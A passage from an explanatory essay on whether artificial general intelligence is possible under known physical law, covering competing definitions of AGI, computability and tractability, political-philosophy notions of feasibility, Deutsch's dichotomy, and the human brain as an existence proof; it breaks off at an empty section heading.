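# Is artificial general intelligence possible under known science, and what would that say about when?

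## What the claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that matches human abilities across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, learning and using language. Whether any such system exists yet is in dispute, and several companies are trying to build one. Writers on the future of AI often start from the statement that AGI is possible under known science, and many of them add that the human brain proves it. Put exactly, the statement is:

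> AGI could exist under the laws of nature that scientists already know, without any need for a new law.

The known-science claim is that artificial general intelligence is possible under known science. The phrase "known science" has no standard source, and people who hold the view word it differently. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark told the *Guardian*, as MIT News records, that intelligence is information processing by elementary particles, and that no law of physics stops people from building machines more intelligent than themselves. In a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Tegmark, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that no physical law prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute better than human brains do.

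Both statements go beyond AGI because they concern superhuman machines. In another respect they are slightly weaker than the known-science claim, because something that no known law forbids may still depend on an undiscovered law. If brains owed part of their ability to an undiscovered physical process, no known law would forbid a machine that used the same process, but an engineer who knew only today's physics could not design one. The known-science claim would then depend on whether a machine could achieve the same abilities without that process.

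### Known laws and missing knowledge

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his books on nanotechnology, uses a similar phrase. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his account of "exploratory engineering", which studies "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside what people will actually do and when. His model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocketry. According to a review of one of Drexler's books on the website Fourmilab, Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. He had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks or guidance system, and could show only that no physical law ruled them out and that known materials would be good enough. Nobody could have worked out from his calculations that the first satellite would go up in 1957.

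The comparison with rocketry somewhat overstates the case for AGI. Tsiolkovsky could calculate how fast a rocket had to travel and how much fuel it needed to reach that speed. Nobody has a theory of intelligence from which they could similarly derive that a machine of a certain design would think as well as a person. Supporters of the known-science claim mostly rely instead on the example of the brain.

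The claim can therefore be true even if nobody yet knows how to build such a system. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used several methods to estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". That software might require a theory of learning or memory that nobody has yet and that might take a century to find. This would not refute the claim. The first builders of aeroplanes had to learn a great deal about wings and propellers, but nobody had to discover a new law of nature first.

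### Three further claims

People often run three further claims together with this one, and each needs evidence of its own.

The known-science claim covers any artificial system, including ones that aren't digital computers. Living neurons that engineers had grown and wired together would qualify, and so would an analogue device that exploited some chemical property of brain tissue. Someone can therefore accept the claim and still doubt that a program running on silicon chips could do everything a brain does. The physicist David Deutsch rejects that doubt because he argues that a general-purpose computer can simulate any finite physical system, but his argument isn't part of the known-science claim.

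Another claim is that people will build an AGI. This requires somebody to find a workable design and pay for it, without being stopped by a war, a law or a change of mind. The last claim is that people will build one soon, which depends on how fast research is moving and how much remains to be done. Physics is of very little help in judging either claim.

The article by Hawking and his co-authors shows how easily a reader can slide from a claim about possibility to one about timing. Two paragraphs after the sentence about particles, they imagine an alien civilisation sending word that it will arrive in a few decades, and they compare humanity's casual response with its handling of AI. Their reasons for thinking in decades come at the start of the article, where they mention self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and unprecedented investment. Those reasons concern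 the pace of research in 2014, and the sentence about particles adds nothing to them.

### Definitions of AGI

AGI has no agreed definition, and the current ones differ in what they take as the standard.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It adapts the tests that psychologists give to people and divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total score, and 100% means AGI. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, a score of 27%, and its successor GPT-5 a score of 57%. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and specialised economic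 know-how, and they compare an AI with a single educated person, not with the pooled skills of all educated people.

The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is still a common reference point, although OpenAI gave AGI less prominence in the principles it published in 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

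The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of tests for AI systems. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match humans' efficiency at learning new skills, an idea it takes from the AI researcher François Chollet. The argument for this standard is that developers can produce skill at any given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. The third test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts the actions a system takes to solve an environment on first contact and compares the count with the human one. A system beats the test if, on average over a set of private environments, it is at least as efficient with its actions as people are. The paper mentions computing power as another resource one might count, but the score counts only actions, so a system could in principle pass while using far more computation than any brain.

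The known-science claim is easiest to establish on the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because an educated adult is a physical system that meets the standard by definition. The same is true of the learning standard, which is set by how efficiently people learn. The claim is harder to establish on OpenAI's definition, because no individual outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, or could do most jobs even passably. Human workers show only that some physical system can do each job. The claim therefore needs an extra premise, which seems likely enough, that a single machine or a group of machines could combine the skills of many specialists and outperform them.

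A condition on price makes the standard even harder to meet. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a definition close to "AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less". They point out that even a superhuman AGI would not qualify if it were expensive. The laws of nature alone do not determine whether a machine will cost less to run than a person's wage.

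Forecasts are just as sensitive to wording. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites survey results in which experts gave 2047 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The even-odds date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though the two descriptions sound nearly alike.

The same author used five families of definition to assess the argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The argument succeeded under the family that measures task performance and failed under three others. The result under the economic family was undecided because evidence that AI had replaced workers was lacking. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today. The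 differences among them are more informative because all five assessments used the same evidence about the systems.

Majumdar (2026) goes further in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that "AGI" has no definite meaning until four things are specified: a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory, data and computing power. "Human-level" specifies none of them, since people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools. This is a serious objection to a forecast, which may be true or false depending on what is specified. It is a weaker objection to the known-science claim, because for any set of tasks that a person can do within the given budget, however the tasks are weighted, that person is a physical system that meets the specification.

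### Algorithms and the growth of cost

Much of the argument about AGI relies on a few ideas from the theory of computation. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that can be followed without judgement, such as the steps of long division. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described the Turing machine, an idealised device for carrying out algorithms. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of the other machine. General-purpose computers work on this principle. A problem is computable if some Turing machine solves it, however long that takes.

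Some problems are not computable. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, stopping if H predicts that it will run forever and running forever otherwise. H would be wrong about this program, so H cannot exist.

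Majumdar uses this result to argue against definitions that require an AGI to solve every problem. Under such a definition, AGI is mathematically impossible and the known-science claim is false. The result doesn't rule out AGI under the ordinary definition, which requires only human abilities, because nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem either.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also reject the widest definitions, but because of limited resources. They reason that a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. The argument is weaker than the one from the halting problem, because tasks overlap and a system that has learned arithmetic can use it in many places. (The authors also deny that humans are general, which is a separate dispute.)

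Computable problems differ enormously in how many steps they take to solve. Let n be the size of a problem. The number of steps grows polynomially if it stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It grows exponentially if each increase of n by one multiplies it by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the textbook method takes n³ multiplications. Opening a lock with n on-off switches by trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The table gives the times for a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

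| Size n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | 8,000 | 8 microseconds | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 million | 1 millisecond | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The last entry is about 2,900 times the present age of the universe. Faster hardware barely helps the exponential method. In the time the original machine needs for n = 100, a machine a thousand times faster could handle n = 1,000 with the polynomial method, but only about n = 110 with the exponential one. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. This convention is rough, since n¹⁰⁰ steps would also take far too long, and many problems that take exponential time in the worst case have good approximate solutions.

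AGI could be possible in principle but still out of reach if the work needed to find it grows exponentially. Suppose the only way to find the right program were to try every string of n binary digits. There are 2ⁿ such strings, and even a very short program has thousands of digits, so nobody would ever have an AGI, even though the known-science claim would be true. Whether the real search is anything like this is contested. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) raises a related worry about adding computing power, data and model size until general intelligence appears: "Scale will eventually work, but eventually is doing all the work in that sentence."

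### Four positions

The known-science claim excludes only the last of the four main positions on AGI. The first is that AGI is possible and near, arriving within years or at most a couple of decades. The extreme form of this view is that AGI has already arrived. The second is that AGI is possible but far off. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 1%, using the definition with a condition on cost. The third is that no law of nature forbids AGI, but building it is infeasible because it would take more computation, data or understanding than people could ever obtain. The fourth is that AGI is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue this in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, on the ground that nobody can perfectly model or emulate the human neurocognitive system.

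Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith establish a practical impossibility, not a logical one, and only for current mathematical techniques. An AGI also need not be a perfect copy of a brain. If Rapaport is right, their argument supports the view that AGI is infeasible with present methods, which is compatible with the known-science claim.

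## Kinds of possibility, from physical law to a date

People who argue about whether AGI is possible often mean different things by "possible", and evidence against its possibility in one sense may not apply to another. The table lists seven senses and what finding would show that AGI is not possible in each.

| Kind | What it means for AGI | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | The description of an AGI contains no contradiction | A proof that the description contradicts itself |
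| Physical possibility | No law of nature forbids an AGI | A law from which it follows that no artificial system can match human abilities |
| Computability | Some step-by-step procedure, run for as long as necessary, does everything an AGI must do | A proof that no algorithm can reproduce some human ability |
| Tractability | The number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem | A proof that every procedure needs faster growth |
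| Technological feasibility | Stated people could build an AGI within a stated time and budget, perhaps by methods they have yet to invent | A demonstration that every route open to them takes too long or costs too much |
| Feasibility with present methods | Existing techniques would be enough, given more money, data or computing power | A limit in those techniques that no affordable amount of money, data or computing power removes |
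| Probability by a date | AGI has a stated chance of existing by a given year | No single outcome, unless the stated chance was 0% or 100%; a long record of badly calibrated forecasts would discredit the forecaster |

Philosophers call physical possibility "nomological", after the Greek word for law. A faster-than-light spaceship is logically possible, because its description contains no contradiction, but relativity makes it physically impossible. The known-science claim is that AGI is physically possible and that the laws scientists already know are enough.

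Computability and tractability apply only to systems that follow step-by-step instructions. An AGI that engineers grew from living neurons might not be such a system, so these two rows don't fit into a sequence in which each step is harder than the one before.

Tractability describes how quickly the computation a method needs grows with the size of the problem. A method that is hopeless on large problems can be quick on small ones, and the builders of an AGI need to succeed only at the human level of difficulty. Even with a proof of intractability, then, no one can work out how much computation AGI would need without knowing the size of the problem. It also matters whether the computation is for finding the program or running it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that finding a human-like program by learning from human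 behaviour is intractable, but they allow that the finished program might run in polynomial time.

### Feasible for whom, and when

Most philosophical work on feasibility comes from political philosophers, who want to know when they may dismiss a proposal, such as ending world poverty, as unrealistic. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, say that a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if "we could actually bring [it] about". They treat feasibility as a relation between agents, actions, outcomes and a historical setting, and they propose two tests for it, both quoted in Hamlin's *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). An outcome fails the binary test if a hard constraint, such as a law of nature, stops the agent from bringing it about. The scalar test compares outcomes by how likely the agent is to succeed if it tries.

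In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) writes both ideas as formulas, where P(O | A) is the probability of outcome O if an agent takes action A.

In the binary sense, an outcome O is feasible if and only if some agent has an available action A for which P(O | A) > 0. In the scalar sense, the feasibility of O is P(O | A*), where A* is the available action that makes O most likely.

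Her example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A nearby fruit-pickers' union that is free to work will almost certainly harvest them in time, while a single person almost certainly won't. Unless we put the single person's chance at exactly zero, the binary test counts the harvest as feasible in both cases, so we need the scalar test to distinguish them. Likewise, anyone who grants even a one-in-a-million chance that some company could build an AGI by 2040 must call it feasible in the binary sense, which doesn't help a forecaster.

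Some hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, are permanent, while others are temporary. Lawford-Smith's example of a temporary one is a construction project that cannot exceed the absolute limits of its budget and workforce. For an AI company, the speed of light is a permanent constraint, and the number of advanced chips that the world's factories can produce this year is a temporary one. Soft constraints, which may be economic, institutional or cultural, make success less likely but don't rule it out. Public hostility would be a soft constraint on an AGI project.

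The choice of agent also matters. Lawford-Smith counts individuals and organised groups as agents, but not a crowd with no way of deciding together. She therefore says that ending global poverty is possible but declines to call it feasible, because every country could take a step towards it but each depends on the others. The claim that humanity could build an AGI in twenty years if it spent a tenth of its income on the project has a similar defect, because nobody decides how humanity spends its income. A claim about a named company or government is much easier to assess.

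Scalar feasibility assumes that the agent tries, so it is still not a forecast. Suppose a government would have a 90% chance of building an AGI by 2045 if it paid for a huge programme, but has only a 5% chance of paying for it. The project is then highly feasible for that government but very unlikely to happen. A forecaster has to account for the agent's motivation. Lawford-Smith leaves it out on purpose because she is interested in what agents ought to do and doesn't want unwillingness to serve as an excuse.

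Hamlin also distinguishes absolute from relative feasibility. Absolute feasibility depends on the true laws of science and the resources that exist, whether or not anyone knows about them, while relative feasibility depends on what people know at the time. Space flight was feasible only in the absolute sense in the early twentieth century, but in both senses by the late twentieth century. On this account, Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculations established its absolute feasibility several decades before it became feasible in the relative sense.

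Hamlin also warns against judging actions one at a time, because actions that are each feasible alone may not be feasible together. For example, a company may be able to afford a new data centre, a large research staff or a power station, but not all three in the same year.

### The difference in quantifiers

Logicians call expressions such as "there is" and "for every" quantifiers. Writing out the quantifiers in the claims about AGI makes it easier to see how the claims differ.

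The **existence claim** is that the laws of nature permit some arrangement of matter x that is an AGI. The **procedure claim** is that there is a procedure p that yields an AGI and that these agents, with this knowledge and this budget, can carry out by year T.

In symbols, the existence claim is ∃x [L(x) ∧ G(x)], where ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", L(x) means the laws permit x, and G(x) means x is an AGI. The procedure claim is ∃p [C(p, a, k, b, T) ∧ Y(p)], where C(p, a, k, b, T) means agents a, with knowledge k and budget b, can carry out p by year T, and Y(p) means p yields an AGI. Only the procedure claim refers to agents, a budget or a year.

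The procedure claim entails the existence claim. Suppose the agents can carry out p and p yields an AGI. Nobody can break a law of nature, so that AGI is an arrangement of matter that the laws permit, which is all the existence claim requires.

The reverse inference fails, because a solution can exist without anyone having a way to find it by a given date. A lock with 100 on-off switches has a setting that opens it, but trying every setting would take trillions of years. Someone who doesn't know the right one could find it by 2100 only with extraordinary luck.

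The lock also shows why the procedure claim has to mention knowledge. In one sense the person can open the lock within minutes, because they are physically able to put every switch in the right position, even though they don't know which positions are right. If some program short enough to type would be an AGI, then in the same sense a typist could produce an AGI by pressing the right keys. Lawford-Smith's scalar formula then seems to make AGI perfectly feasible for any typist, because the best available action is to type the correct program, and the probability of success given that action is 1. The formula gives a sensible answer only if P is the probability given what the agent knows. On that reading, any one setting of the lock has a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰ of being right.

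A procedure can include research, so the agents don't need all the knowledge at the start. Lawford-Smith makes a similar point about a person who speaks no Portuguese but can enrol in a class, and so has the ability to speak it later. The comparison is limited because language students know that the class exists and roughly how long it takes, while no class can teach a theory of learning that nobody has worked out yet.

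Southwood and Wiens argue in *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”* that doing something does not prove it was feasible, because people sometimes succeed by a fluke. By that standard, building an AGI would not by itself prove that it had been feasible. They quote an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which a person may draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt, though nobody has the ability to do so. Estlund concludes that "Actuality proves possibility, but not ability." Lawford-Smith's binary test counts the draw as feasible because its probability was above zero. Southwood and Wiens's notion is more useful for planning, because a company that could succeed only by a fluke has no reason to expect success by any particular year.

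They also apply "feasible" only to things that agents could bring about intentionally, so they say it makes no sense to ask whether a sunrise is feasible. An intelligent system that nobody designed, such as the human brain, can therefore support the existence claim directly but cannot by itself establish the procedure claim.

The quantifiers also determine what would refute each claim. To refute the existence claim, a critic has to show that no arrangement of matter the laws permit would be an AGI. To refute the procedure claim, the critic has to show that every procedure open to these agents before year T would fail. Showing that one procedure fails refutes neither claim. If the speaker names neither the agents nor the year, so that the claim becomes "somebody will manage it some day", no length of time without an AGI could refute it.

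### Perfect chess by exhaustive search

Perfect chess is an example of a task that is computable but far out of reach by one particular method. A program could follow every possible game to its end and then work backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw. Perfect chess is computable because the rules on drawn games stop play from continuing for ever, so this procedure must eventually finish.

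In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) estimated how many games a chess program would have to examine. The estimate starts from about 30 legal moves in a typical position, as The Spectator's *It's a knockout* explains. One move by each side gives about 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, which Shannon rounded to 1,000, or 10³. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, so the number of games is about (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰.

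Shannon imagined a machine that could work through a million games a second. Working through 10¹²⁰ games would take it 10¹²⁰ ÷ 10⁶ = 10¹¹⁴ seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so choosing the first move would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025), a set of university lecture slides, gives Shannon's figure as "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is correct as a lower bound but far below this result. Hsu estimates that current hardware is about 10⁸ times faster than Shannon's imaginary machine. The table adds an unrealistically generous case.

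| Machine | Games per second | Time for the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's imaginary machine | 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years |
| Current hardware, on Hsu's estimate | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁹⁸ years |
| One such machine for every atom in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰) | 10⁹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁸ years |

Even the last time is more than 200 million times the present age of the universe. Better engineering will never make this method work.

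The calculation doesn't rule out other methods. Many different games pass through the same positions, so a program could instead store the best move for each position in a dictionary, an idea also found in Shannon's paper. Common estimates put the number of legal positions at around 10⁴⁴. At 10¹⁴ positions a second, working through them would take about 3 × 10²² years, which is still hopeless but about 10⁷⁶ times quicker than examining every game. A cleverer method might save far more time. In draughts, a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and they had to examine only a tiny fraction of the game's positions. Nobody has shown that chess lacks a similar shortcut.

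Most people who wanted a chess computer also didn't need perfect play. Shannon described programs that look some moves ahead, along either every line of play (Type A) or only the promising ones (Type B), and score the resulting positions with a rough formula. Such programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, though none plays perfectly. The figure of 10¹²⁰ did not prove that computers would never beat a world champion, because it applies to playing perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game, and beating a champion requires neither perfect play nor a complete search.

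Arguments that AGI would take too much computation need checking for which method they assume and what they count as AGI. A calculation might show that trying every possible program would take longer than the age of the universe, but that wouldn't rule out other ways of finding one that works. Similarly, a result about reproducing human behaviour perfectly may not apply to a system that matches human abilities but makes different mistakes.

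### Deutsch's dichotomy

David Deutsch, the physicist who argues that a computer can simulate any finite physical system, denies that there is a lasting gap between what the laws of nature permit and what people can do. The reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quote the central passage of his book. Deutsch says there that any physical change someone might want to make, whatever the deadline, budget or other conditions, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". By this argument, if no law forbids turning sand, copper and electricity into an AGI, people with the right knowledge could do it.

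*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on Deutsch's ideas, calls this his "momentous dichotomy" and notes that it sounds like a tautology to say people can solve a problem if they know how. The essay replies that Deutsch is claiming that only the laws of nature can put knowledge permanently out of reach.

That claim has content, because some people reject it. Deutsch reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins thinks human brains may be unable to understand much of the universe, since they did not evolve for that purpose. Someone with this view could hold that AGI breaks no law of nature and that a design for one exists in the abstract, but that no human will ever be clever enough to find it. Deutsch would deny this. He argues in the book that if no amount of knowledge could ever bring about some transformation, that fact would be a regularity in nature, and its explanation would be a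 law of nature or a consequence of one. This argument makes the dichotomy harder to refute but less informative, because any permanent barrier now counts as a consequence of the laws, even one that nobody could have foreseen from the laws themselves.

The limits on time and resources in Deutsch's statement apply to the transformation itself, but not to acquiring the knowledge it requires. Opening the 100-switch lock within a minute is achievable in Deutsch's sense, given the right knowledge, but that knowledge is a list of 100 switch positions that might take trillions of years to find. Similarly, a team that already had a complete design might be able to build an AGI in a year for a billion dollars, while people starting from today's knowledge might need ten years, or three hundred, to reach that design.

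Applying the dichotomy to the research doesn't help. Getting from today's knowledge to a working AGI design within ten years is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. Here, that would mean knowing which experiments to run and which ideas to abandon, and anyone who knew that would already have done much of the work. We would still need to find out how long it takes to get that knowledge.

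Each combination of a deadline and a resource budget defines a different transformation, and the dichotomy provides no way to determine which are physically possible. Running an AGI might be physically possible with the output of a power station but not with the power supply of a laptop. The dichotomy guarantees that there is a boundary between the possible and impossible combinations, but finding it would take a theory of how much physical activity intelligence requires.

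Deutsch draws no conclusion about timing. He holds that the future of civilisation is unknowable because nobody has yet created the knowledge that will affect it. He also described the success of the search for thinking machines in the 58 years after Turing's paper on the subject as "nil". That period ended in 2008, long before the current generation of AI systems, so his verdict is weak evidence about the field today. But it shows that a person can be certain that AGI is possible and see no sign that it is close.

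The philosopher Jerry Fodor put the sceptical point more bluntly in 2005. "Flying pigs are also possible in principle," he wrote; "possible in principle bakes no bread." He was replying to the psychologist Steven Pinker's *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), which defended the theory that the mind is a naturally selected system of organs of computation. Their dispute was about how human minds work, but van Rooij and colleagues quote the remark in their argument about engineering, where it applies just as well.

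Deutsch and Fodor can both be right. Perhaps genetic engineers with enough knowledge could produce a small, light pig with wings, but nobody concludes that one is coming. Still, a possibility result is more useful than Fodor's remark suggests. An inventor who wants money for a perpetual motion machine deserves none, because the laws of thermodynamics rule the machine out whatever the research discovers. If AGI is physically possible, its backers can't be turned away for that reason, and it makes sense to ask them about methods and costs.

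### Two opposite errors

One error is to assume that because artificial general intelligence is possible, it must be near. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that there were already machines that could think, learn and create. He expected that "in a visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. Van Rooij and colleagues cite this as an early case of the belief that thinking machines must be practical to build because human thought is a form of computation. Simon was also extrapolating from programs that worked, including his own General Problem Solver. But those programs solved small, well-defined puzzles, and the belief that thought is computation was no basis for estimating how much harder the remaining problems would be.

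Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a tractable procedure that is certain to find an AGI if there is one to find. This is roughly what "inevitable" requires if it means that the search is bound to succeed within a realistic time. The requirement doesn't apply to a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by some year, because a search can have a good chance of success without being guaranteed to succeed.

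The opposite error is to conclude that no procedure will ever produce an AGI, or that no arrangement of matter could be one, because the procedures tried so far have failed. Decades of failure with one technique are good evidence against that technique and weaker evidence against the next one, which may share few of its faults. They are very weak evidence that the laws of nature rule out AGI.

People often answer this error with examples from history, most often flight. Southwood and Wiens call the political version of this reply the Appeal to History. In that version, abolishing the slave trade once seemed infeasible but happened, so it must have been feasible all along, and proposals that seem infeasible now may well be feasible too. They object that an event can happen without having been feasible beforehand. A simpler weakness matters more for AGI. People remember the predictions of impossibility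 that turned out to be wrong, and forget the many inventions that sceptics rightly dismissed, such as perpetual motion machines and chemical recipes for turning lead into gold. The example of flight is a good reply to anyone who says that nobody can build an AGI because nobody has, but it doesn't indicate whether AGI can be built.

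## The human brain as an existence proof

An existence proof is an actual example which shows that things of its kind can exist. Many supporters of the known-science claim treat the human brain as one. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calls the brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

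1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. Physical processes produce human intelligence.
3. Whatever physical processes produce unaided, people could in principle also produce by arranging matter deliberately.
4. Therefore an artificial general intelligence is physically possible.

A brain is an example of general intelligence, but not an artificial one, so it can't prove alone that artificial general intelligence is possible. The argument also needs the premise about deliberate arrangement.

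### Whether humans are generally intelligent

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS", because people use it to mean human intelligence, which he said only looks general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his example of chess, where people lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves, "so we suck at it". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He also found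 it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

Hassabis's point about invention is better than his point about computability. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and patience can carry out any algorithm. Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), explained digital computers in much the same way, as machines that do whatever a human clerk could do with a book of fixed rules. But a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could also carry out any algorithm, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Learning anything computable would be far more impressive, but Hassabis says that brains can do this only "in theory". Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, reply that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

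The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already made a more formal case against human generality in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By this standard, humans aren't general if a machine can learn even one task that no human can. His candidates include working out a password from the sound of typing and telling from a retinal photograph whether someone smokes. Specialised AI programs could do both in 2020.

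Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's in which a surgeon cuts the million or so nerve fibres running from each of an infant's eyes to the brain, and inserts a device that shuffles their signals into a fixed random order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people, because the connections in the visual cortex are mostly local and suit an image whose neighbouring points arrive side by side. A learning program that made no assumptions about neighbours would do equally well with either order. Nobody has tried this on a child, but the example illustrates how much human learning may depend on built-in expectations.

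If AGI meant a system that could learn everything learnable, these examples would defeat the argument from the brain, because humans would not have general intelligence. But on the ordinary definition, humans qualify trivially. Goldfeder and colleagues call this circular, because people define generality in human terms and then present humanity as the model of it. They have a point about the word "general", but replacing it with "as capable as humans" leaves the conclusion the same: a machine could do everything people can do. The brain is not evidence that a machine could exceed human abilities. The evidence that a machine can recover a password from sound comes from the programs that do it.

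LeCun accepts the conclusion. In another interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will some day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* suggests that a reasonable version of his view would be a "purely terminological" complaint about AGI, which seems right on the question of possibility. LeCun and Hassabis are also fairly close on the work that remains. LeCun thinks AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and Hassabis says he wouldn't be surprised if it needed a small number. They differ more about dates, since LeCun calls predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional.

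The dispute over generality matters more for research strategy. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet asks whether human intelligence is an instance of a universal method. If it is, the goal of AI research is to find that method, and reverse-engineering the brain could be the shortest path. If it is a broad but makeshift ability that suits human tasks and little else, there may be no such method to find. Chollet gives reasons to suspect the latter. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of cities, but in tests he cites, they did worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule of always going to the farthest city next.

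### Whether physical processes produce human intelligence

Dualists hold that the mind is something over and above the physical body. In the seventeenth century René Descartes described it as a separate substance that takes up no space and acts on the body through the brain. Anyone who agrees with him denies that physical processes are enough to produce human intelligence. When a mathematician works out a proof, on this view, part of the work happens outside the physical world. The human example would then show only that a body joined to a soul can be intelligent, and engineers know how to arrange only bodies. (A dualist could still expect AGI if souls might join suitable machines as they join embryos.)

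Some dualists accept the premise. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that conscious experience is not physical, but he accepts that physical causes account for everything people do and say. Since AGI is defined only by abilities, his dualism does not rule it out.

The main evidence against Descartes's dualism is that physical changes to the brain alter thinking in specific ways. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Molaison could still converse and reason, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. Such cases don't rule out dualism by themselves, since a damaged radio also distorts a broadcast that comes from elsewhere. But if the brain received signals from a nonphysical mind, some neurons would have to fire without sufficient physical cause, and physiologists have found none that do. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin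 and Andrew Huxley showed that the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the cell membrane accounts for the nerve impulse in squid. Nobody has traced a whole human thought in such detail, so the case that thinking is a physical process is inductive, though strong.

People can also accept the premise and still reject AGI. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call their position a version of strict materialism, but they object that nobody can adequately model the brain. That objection concerns the step from the brain to a computer, and it wouldn't apply to engineers who grew a brain without modelling it.

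The premise also doesn't specify which physical processes are involved. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that human understanding depends on an undiscovered theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics. If he is right, the brain is still an existence proof of general intelligence, but it no longer shows that known science is enough. Most physicists and neuroscientists doubt his proposal. The brain consists of ordinary atoms at body temperature, and experimenters have tested the known laws thoroughly under such conditions.

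### Growing a brain and constructing one

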